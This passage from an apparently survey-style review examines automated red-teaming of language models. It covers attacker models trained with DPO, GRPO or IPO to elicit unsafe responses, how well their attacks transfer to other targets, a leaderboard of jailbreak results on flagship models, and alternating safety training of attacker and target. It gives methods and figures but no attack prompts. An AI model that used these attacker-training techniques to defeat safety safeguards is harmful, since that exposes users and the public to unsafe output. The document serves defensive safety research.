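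The rule that all five responses must be unsafe, which apparently applies to the tests as well, makes the gain look larger than counting single responses would. If every prompt from an attacker were equally effective, a rate of 21.1% would mean that 73% of individual responses were unsafe, and 56.2% would mean 89%. Real prompts vary a lot in effectiveness, so the share of unsafe responses probably changed by more than 16 points, but the change could still be well below 35. One benefit of the criterion is that it excludes near-copies of earlier successes, so the attacker couldn't raise its score by making small changes to one prompt.

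The strongest evidence comes from policies that the attacker never trained on. Hu and colleagues trained it on the nine policies where the untrained attacker did best, then tested it on those nine and the other five. Success rates rose two to four times on both groups and exceeded 10% on four of the five new policies. Memorising successful prompts would not easily explain the gains on the new policies. However, success on these policies began to fall with more than 3,000 training pairs per policy, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

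The attacker's generalisation to new policies shows that it learned something broad about the target, or about Llama Guard 3, which judged both the training and test responses. It doesn't show whether DPO was necessary. An attacker trained only to imitate the 2,000 winning prompts per policy might also have generalised, but the main experiments don't include such an attacker.

#### The NVIDIA attacker

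Padmakumar and colleagues changed both the goals and the measure of success, so they tested two kinds of generalisation at once. The untrained model was a fairly strong baseline because it received the same detailed instructions as the trained attackers.

| Attacker | Trained goals | Unseen goals |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 33.89% | 20.87% |
| Best on validation data | 85% | 29.35% |
| Best of those trained against Qwen3-8B | – | 37.8% |

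GRPO multiplied the success rate by 2.5 on trained goals but by only 1.4 on unseen goals. For unseen goals, 29.35% is the fairer figure to quote, because Padmakumar and colleagues chose the attacker that achieved it without looking at its results on those goals. They saw the results before singling out the attacker that scored 37.8%, although they had used validation data to select it from its own training runs.

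The change of judge may explain part of the difference between the two columns. Every attacker also scored zero on the mismatched unseen goals, which lowers both the trained and untrained averages and makes the absolute gain look smaller. But success on some unseen goals peaked before training ended, and Padmakumar and colleagues suspect overfitting after the first pass through the data.

The reward also penalised badly formatted output, and some of the gain may have come from better formatting. If the untrained model often produced text from which the system couldn't extract an attack, training could have raised the success rate without improving any attack. The paper's main results don't separate malformed output from attacks that the target resisted. A developer could check this by computing the success rate among well-formed attacks only.

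### Other explanations for the gains

#### Fresh data

Online training isn't necessary for a large gain. When the attacker trained on a fixed set of pairs, its success rate rose by 35 points in Jailbreak-Zero and by 33 in the first round of SEAS. Both sets came from the attacker's own prompts, so these results don't show that ranking an existing collection would work as well. TroubleLLM ranked an existing collection and had the weakest results, but it also used the weakest score and the oldest models.

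Hardy and colleagues' case for online training is plausible, but they didn't train an offline version for comparison. They could test it by collecting all the pairs from the untrained attacker, training on them with IPO for the same number of steps, and measuring how far below 39% the success rate falls.

#### Better scores

An attacker can also improve because its scorer is better at recognising unsafe responses. TroubleLLM learned from text similarity, ASTPrompter, SEAS and Jailbreak-Zero from versions of Llama Guard, and the NVIDIA attacker from a judge with a rubric. The studies also differ in attacker, target, loss and test, so comparing their results can't show which scorer helped most or which loss is best. None of the main experiments described here trains the same attacker with two ranking losses on the same candidates.

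Perez and colleagues also achieved large gains without comparing candidates for the same context. They did so by imitating successful questions and by reinforcement learning on a classifier's score, and neither method built preference pairs or normalised rewards within a group. Feedback from the target can therefore be very effective without an explicit ranking, which is the main reason not to credit ranking with all of the gain measured from before to after training.

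#### More queries

All the trained attackers learned from large numbers of responses, but the untrained baselines had no equivalent budget. SEAS collected 125,000 responses in its first round, and Jailbreak-Zero collected 100,000 for each policy. The NVIDIA attacker used about 543,000 if it wrote five attacks for each of its 36,220 instructions in each of three epochs.

The responses collected before training may already include much of what a developer wants. At a success rate of 54.89%, SEAS's first 125,000 responses would have included nearly 69,000 unsafe ones before the attacker had any DPO training. Jailbreak-Zero's untrained attacker would have found about 4,200 successful prompts per policy on average. A developer who needs only 2,000 per policy, say for a safety test, could stop before training the attacker.

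Repeated attempts also close part of the gap. If each attempt by the untrained NVIDIA attacker succeeded independently 33.89% of the time, five attempts at the same instruction would give at least one success 87% of the time, slightly more often than one attempt by the trained attacker. On unseen goals, two untrained attempts would give at least one success 37% of the time, compared with 29% for one trained attempt. Real attempts aren't independent, because some goals are much harder than others, so the untrained attacker would need more attempts than this. Still, a modest gain in success rate may be worth little if responses are easy to obtain.

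Training is more valuable when the developer will use the attacker many times, or when successes are rare. Once the pool has been collected, Jailbreak-Zero's untrained attacker needs about 24 responses to find each further success, and the trained one needs about nine. For the policies on which the untrained attacker almost always failed, finding successes through more sampling would have been slow.

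#### A supervised start

Examples of successful attacks can help even when the attacker later learns from the target. *Jailbreak-R1* compared a GRPO attacker that began with supervised fine-tuning on 2,000 selected attack examples with one that skipped that step. Averaged over eight target models, the success rate was 65.3% with the examples and 56.1% without them. The version without them did slightly better on the least protected target, Vicuna-7B, so the examples seem to matter more when attacks are hard to find.

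The nine-point difference measures the effect of the supervised examples, since both versions had GRPO training. Several of the other attackers also started from existing attack data, so some of their success may come from that data rather than from ranking. SEAS reports the success rate before DPO, which gives a baseline for judging the effect of ranking. But TroubleLLM learned its attack style and its ranking together, and ASTPrompter mixed outside examples into its training, so their results can't show how much ranking contributed.

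Selecting prompts by how the target responds very probably raises the rate of unsafe responses. It is still unclear whether a ranking loss raises it further than training the attacker to imitate only the higher-ranked prompts. The scored pools from Jailbreak-Zero or SEAS would be enough to answer this with moderate effort. The developer would need no new training data, only a second training run without the lower-ranked prompts and a test of both attackers.

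### The studies side by side

The table starts with the comparison closest to the ideal experiment and ends with the simple before-and-after comparisons.

| Study | Ranked attacker | Comparison | Other differences | Judge shared with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, RQMF | Toxicity 9.60 | 8.28 without RQMF | Possibly the choice of prompts to imitate | No |
| Hardy and colleagues, IPO | 39.0% | 5.7% for AdvPrompter | Search method, reward and settings | Yes |
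| Hardy and colleagues, IPO | 39.0% | 7.4% for supervised fine-tuning | Data, target feedback and online sampling | Yes |
| Diao and colleagues, one round of DPO | 88.21% | 54.89% before DPO | 125,000 responses and further training | Apparently |
| Hu and colleagues, DPO | 56.2% | 21.1% before DPO | 100,000 responses per policy and further training | Yes |
| Padmakumar and colleagues, GRPO, trained goals | 85% | 33.89% before GRPO | About 543,000 responses and further training | Same rubrics, larger judge |
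| Padmakumar and colleagues, GRPO, unseen goals | 29.35% | 20.87% before GRPO | About 543,000 responses and further training | No |

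## Transfer to other models and use in safety training

Most of the success rates in the previous section are for attacks on the model that each attacker trained against. An attacker is more useful if its prompts also work on other models, and if developers can use them to make a target model safer.

### Attackers on targets they never trained against

Hardy and colleagues trained four ASTPrompter attackers, each a fine-tuned copy of the model it was trained to attack, and then tried every attacker on all four targets. The table shows the mean probability that Llama Guard 3 assigned to the label "unsafe" for the target's text.

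| Target | Llama attacker | Mistral attacker | Qwen attacker | TinyLlama attacker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.227 | 0.701 | 0.231 | 0.070 | 0.307 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.205 | 0.758 | 0.217 | 0.059 | 0.310 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.238 | 0.705 | 0.249 | 0.069 | 0.315 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.223 | 0.661 | 0.245 | 0.066 | 0.299 |
| Average | 0.223 | 0.706 | 0.236 | 0.066 | |

The score depends almost entirely on the attacker. The attackers averaged 0.325 on the models they had trained against and 0.302 on the other models, so they lost very little in transfer.

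One explanation is that the four targets share weaknesses because they all learned from large amounts of similar text. Another is that the targets simply continue what the attacker writes. None of them was trained for chat, and a model that is good at continuing a hateful passage will usually produce more hateful text.

Hardy and colleagues suspect that the Mistral attacker did so well because Mistral's pretraining lacked the safety filtering that Llama's had. But then Mistral should also have been the easiest target, and it scored almost the same as Llama. A better explanation may be that the missing filters made the Mistral attacker more likely to write offensive text, which every target then continued. Scoring the attacker's text on its own would help settle this, but Hardy and colleagues scored only the target's text and the two together. Each attacker also started from the same model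 as its training target, so the results can't show whether the starting model or the training target made the Mistral attacker strong.

Chat models with safety training are a better test because they can refuse a prompt. Diao and colleagues tried the SEAS attackers on five such models, none of which they had used for feedback during training. The last column gives the best result among five other sources of attack prompts.

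| Target | Before DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16.0% | 31.0% | 35.2% | 66.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 18.3% | 37.0% | 53.3% | 86.1% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 6.0% | 21.1% | 21.7% | 56.7% | 33.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.6% | 11.0% | 12.9% | 17.7% | 27.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 45.2% | 83.4% | 92.6% | 97.2% | 84.8% |

The attacker's success rate rose in every round on every model, so what it learned clearly transfers. How well it transfers depends heavily on the target. The final attacker succeeded 97.2% of the time against Mistral but 17.7% against Llama-3-8B, where prompts from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, did better. For GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, most of the gain came in the third round, when the attacker trained against a target that had already been through two rounds of safety training. Training against a harder target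 may produce attacks that work more widely, but one training run can't establish this.

Transfer can also fail almost completely. In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker with and without two safeguards against repetition: updating the target during training, and penalising prompts that resembled earlier successes. With neither safeguard, the attacker succeeded 98.2% of the time against one weakly protected model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, but only 0.2% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its prompts were nearly identical, with a diversity score of 0.004 out of 1. With both safeguards, the diversity score was 0.588 and the success rates were 85.4% and 6.6%. Tan and colleagues call both rates high, which overstates the second. They also found that an attacker trained against several models at once did better on all three test models than one trained against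 a single model.

### How recent targets compare

Most of these targets date from 2023 to 2025, and some current models are much harder to attack. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four flagship models in July 2026 for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They combined publicly known techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, and applied them to requests about mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks. They called an attack universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five domains.

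| Target | Universal attacks, random (of 1,000) | Universal attacks, expert-guided (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The developer seems to matter more than the release date. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the earlier models from the last two developers, also had no universal failures. Grok 4.5 no longer had the biological weaknesses of Grok 4.3, but it had a similar or larger number in the other four domains.

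These results don't show how the same models would fare against a trained attacker. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to a target's responses, and they tested the domains where developers have worked hardest on safeguards. Still, SEAS's 66% against GPT-4 may not carry over to a current model.

### Training the target in alternating rounds

SEAS trains both the attacker and the target on each batch of exchanges. The attacker learns from pairs of prompts, while the target learns through DPO to prefer a safe response to an unsafe one for the same prompt. Diao and colleagues used 2,000 of these response pairs per round. To preserve the target's general abilities, they added 7,000 pairs of ordinary data in the first round and 14,000 in each later round.

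They then tested every attacker against every version of the target, starting from Llama-3-8B:

| Attacker | Original target | Target after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| After round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| After round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| After round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

The target's failure rate against the original attacker fell from 54.9% to 3.1%, but the same target failed 74.0% of the time against the final attacker.

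The order of training explains the difference. In each round, the attacker and the target both learn from exchanges between their previous versions. The target after round 2, for example, had trained on prompts from the round-1 attacker, which then succeeded against it only 14.6% of the time. Once the attacker had trained on that target's responses, it succeeded 92.9% of the time. After the same kind of training against the two earlier targets, the attacker succeeded 88.2% and 90.6% of the time. Safety training therefore gave little protection against an attacker that kept learning from the target, although the later attackers had also received more training in total.

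The result was quite different when Diao and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-3B. The newly trained attackers' success rates were 51.4%, 29.8% and 7.2%, and the final target failed only 1.1% of the time against the final attacker. Diao and colleagues describe the two experiments as consistent, but the attacker kept up with the target in the first experiment and fell far behind in the Qwen one. The smaller attacker may have had too few successes left to learn from. The Qwen target may also have started refusing nearly everything, which attack success rates alone can't rule out.

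#### Other prompts and ordinary use

On SEAS's own test set, the Llama target's failure rate fell from 62.2% to 7.0%, below GPT-4's 15.5%. On two public test sets outside SEAS, the target's rate fell from 24.9% to 5.1% and from 20.4% to 2.5%, while GPT-4's rates were 1.7% and 0.45%. The claim that the target became about as safe as GPT-4 therefore holds only for prompts like those the attacker learned from.

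Training also protected the target unevenly. The original target failed on 52.7% of plain harmful requests and 63.4% of disguised ones. After three rounds, it failed on 17.0% of the plain requests and 5.7% of the disguised ones. The attacker probably wrote few plain requests, so the target had less training on them. The target also wrongly refused fewer of 300 harmless prompts written in the style of the attacks, so it hadn't just learned to refuse anything that looked like one.

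The target model remained useful after safety training. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following, rose from 7.09 to 7.45 out of 10. Its score on a harder benchmark, Arena-Hard, rose from 4.6 to 13.3, but a model trained on only the ordinary data reached 13.4, so the gain did not come from the safety pairs. Wrong refusals stayed roughly level on XSTest, which contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and 200 harmful prompts for contrast.

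Diao and colleagues also trained the original target once on the data from all three rounds. It failed on 26.8% of the SEAS test set, compared with 7.0% for the target trained in stages. Both were trained on the same data, so fresh prompts can't explain the gap. As with the attacker, resetting DPO's reference model each round lets the target move further from the original model overall. In staged training, the target also learns from responses given by its latest version.

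### Adversarial Preference Learning

Wang and colleagues trained the same target with a learning attacker and with a frozen one, a comparison that SEAS lacks. In each round, the likelihood-based reward ranks the attacker's rewrites of 1,024 prompts. The attacker trains on the best and worst rewrite of each prompt. The target trains on the best one, learning to favour the original preferred answer over the dispreferred one. Both models train with DPO for eight steps.

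The table shows results for Mistral-7B-Instruct on four kinds of attack built from HarmBench requests. Another language model, Mixtral, rewrites the requests for the zero-shot attacks, and for the few-shot attacks it also gets five successful examples. GCG optimises a string of characters against the particular target. CAPO, a competing method, trains the target on small changes to the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model.

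| Training | Direct request | Zero-shot | Few-shot | GCG | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.25% | 46.25% | 43.75% | 67.50% | 20.00% |
| DPO on original prompts | 32.50% | 33.00% | 33.75% | 58.75% | 29.33% |
| CAPO | 33.75% | 27.50% | 40.00% | 53.75% | 28.67% |
| Frozen attacker | 31.25% | 30.50% | 37.50% | 55.00% | 31.56% |
| Learning attacker, reward model | 22.50% | 23.25% | 22.50% | 48.75% | 38.44% |
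| Learning attacker, likelihood reward | 11.25% | 16.00% | 23.75% | 41.25% | 40.89% |

The frozen attacker's rewrites were hardly better as training data than the original prompts. When the attacker learned from its ranked rewrites, attack success rates fell by another 14 to 20 percentage points. This is the most direct evidence that training an attacker on ranked prompts can make a target safer, even against attacks that the attacker never wrote. But GCG still succeeded 41% of the time. Like the newly trained attackers in SEAS, it searches for weaknesses after the target's safety training has finished.

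The last column shows that refusals doubled. Wang and colleagues describe these as wrong refusals on 250 harmless prompts, and they list more false refusals as a limitation of the method. However, 40.89% of 250 is 102.2 refusals, which is impossible with one response per prompt. The figures in that column all match whole numbers out of 450, the size of the full XSTest set including its 200 harmful prompts. If the rate covers all 450, refusals rose from 90 to 184, and some of the new ones were probably correct, though the figures don't show how many.

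Other side effects were small. The MT-Bench score fell from 6.78 to 6.59. In a length-adjusted comparison of the trained and original models, GPT-4 chose the trained model's answers 46.5% of the time, about the same as for plain DPO (47.2%).

The headline result, that GPT-4o judged the trained model more harmless than the original in 83.3% of comparisons, deserves less weight. It comes from 60 prompts, and the frozen-attacker version won 80.0%, a difference of two prompts. Wang and colleagues also tried 20 combinations of attacker and target settings, and the best one gave the same 83.3%. If they chose it using the same 60 prompts, the figure is probably too high. On the larger set of HH-RLHF test prompts, Llama Guard classified 5.88% of the original model's responses as unsafe, compared with 0.43% for the trained model and 2.12% for plain DPO.

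Llama-3-8B-Instruct was already much safer, so the method had less room to improve it. The success rate of few-shot attacks fell from 17.5% to 6.25%, that of GCG from 16.25% to 13.75%, and that of direct requests from 7.5% to 6.25%. The drop for direct requests is probably a single request, because all the direct-request rates are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests 80 test requests. MT-Bench scores and XSTest refusals barely changed.

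### Training the judge as well

Tan and colleagues also train the evaluator. The attacker, the defender (their name for the target) and the evaluator start as copies of one Qwen3 model and take turns training with GRPO. The attacker starts from 200 HarmBench requests and nine ways of disguising them. The defender's reward is −1 for an unsafe response, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for a safe response that offers useful guidance, so refusing everything isn't its best strategy. The evaluator learns to classify responses into these three kinds, using the majority vote of several other models as labels.

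Over 16 rounds, the 14-billion-parameter attacker's success rate rose from 21.8% to 67.8% against Qwen3-8B, and from 13% to 32% against a version of Qwen3-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The defender, which was the same size, became safer on public benchmarks that weren't the source of the training requests. After ten rounds, attack success had fallen from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench 2024 and from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailBreakBench. These benchmarks contain fixed prompts, and Tan and colleagues don't report how the final defender fares against the final attacker, a comparison that was revealing in SEAS.

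The defenders kept their general abilities. Across three model sizes and four tests of coding, science, mathematics and instruction-following, scores rose in seven cases and fell in five, by at most 2.2 points. None of these tests measures how often the defenders refuse harmless requests, so it's unclear whether the reward for useful guidance worked as intended.

It's also hard to tell how much the third role, the evaluator, contributes. Its accuracy on a three-way test rose from 97.0% to 98.2% for the largest model, from 54.9% to 64.3% for the middle one and from 48.2% to 56.2% for the smallest. The two smaller defenders may therefore have trained on rewards that were wrong more than a third of the time, yet their failure rates also fell. Either the evaluator is more accurate on training responses than on the test, or the defender can learn from rewards that noisy. A run with a frozen evaluator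 would help show how much training the evaluator matters, but the published ablations change only how the attacker is trained.

### Hardening GPT-2

Hardy and colleagues tried a simpler use of ASTPrompter's output on GPT-2, a 2019 model with no safety training. They built preference pairs from Reddit conversations, with a trained attacker's continuation as the rejected text and an untrained model's as the preferred text. GPT-2 thus learned not to write like the attacker, but it saw no examples of good replies to an attack.

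They then tested it against the TinyLlama attacker on two sets of openings. The mean unsafety of GPT-2's own text fell from 0.082 to 0.046 (44%) on one set and from 0.160 to 0.076 (53%) on the other. The mean for the attacker's and GPT-2's text together fell by only 15% and 12%. The smaller drop is expected, because GPT-2's training can't change what the attacker writes, but a developer who scores whole conversations could miss most of an improvement in the target.

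The test was easy because the TinyLlama attacker was by far the weakest of the four in the transfer experiment. Hardy and colleagues call the investigation preliminary, and they didn't report whether GPT-2 wrote ordinary text as well as it had before.

### Why a target can beat its own attacker and fail against others

Safety training changes a target's behaviour mostly on prompts similar to those used in the training. Suppose ten kinds of attack each succeed 40% of the time, and the attacker uses only three of them. If training blocks those three completely, the attacker's success rate falls from 40% to zero, but someone who uses all ten kinds equally will still succeed 28% of the time. The gap between these two rates grows as the attacker's output narrows, and the previous sections showed that rewarding success tends to narrow that output.

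Retesting with the same attacker can therefore make a model look safer than it is. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues) built attack prompts from lists of topics, personas, goals and tactics, favoring items that had worked before. The results were used to retrain both Qwen3-1.7B and the reward model that guided its training. The share of attempts that found a vulnerability then fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. Liang and colleagues take this as proof that the repair was comprehensive, but the second round apparently built its prompts the same way. They acknowledge that ARES isn't designed to stop GCG attacks and covers only single-turn text.

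Liang and colleagues also compared training data from four red-teaming methods, using 3,000 successful prompts from each and the same training procedure. One method, FERRET, ranks candidate prompts with a reward model. The model trained on its data responded safely to 82% of HarmBench requests, within a narrow range of 81% to 86%. Ranking gave no obvious advantage here, though FERRET is only one way of doing it. The other training data mattered more for usefulness. When they left out examples that discourage needless refusals, wrong refusals in their full system rose from 10% to 19%.

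One response to the coverage problem is to let the attacker and the target adapt continuously. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train one model to play both roles. The attacker also rewrites harmless requests and is rewarded when the target refuses them, which discourages blanket refusal. An attacker trained against a fixed target converged on a few themes, while the self-play attacker's prompts were 17.8% more varied. They report that attack success against models with earlier safety training fell by up to 95% across 14 benchmarks.

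They also prove that the defender would be safe against every prompt if training reached a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. The defender can always refuse and score zero, so its average score at equilibrium can't be negative. If any prompt drew a response that scored below zero, the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt, so no such prompt can exist at equilibrium. The proof assumes an attacker that could find any weakness, whereas a real one searches only near the prompts it already writes. The reward model also defines what counts as safe, so the guarantee doesn't cover harm that it fails to detect.
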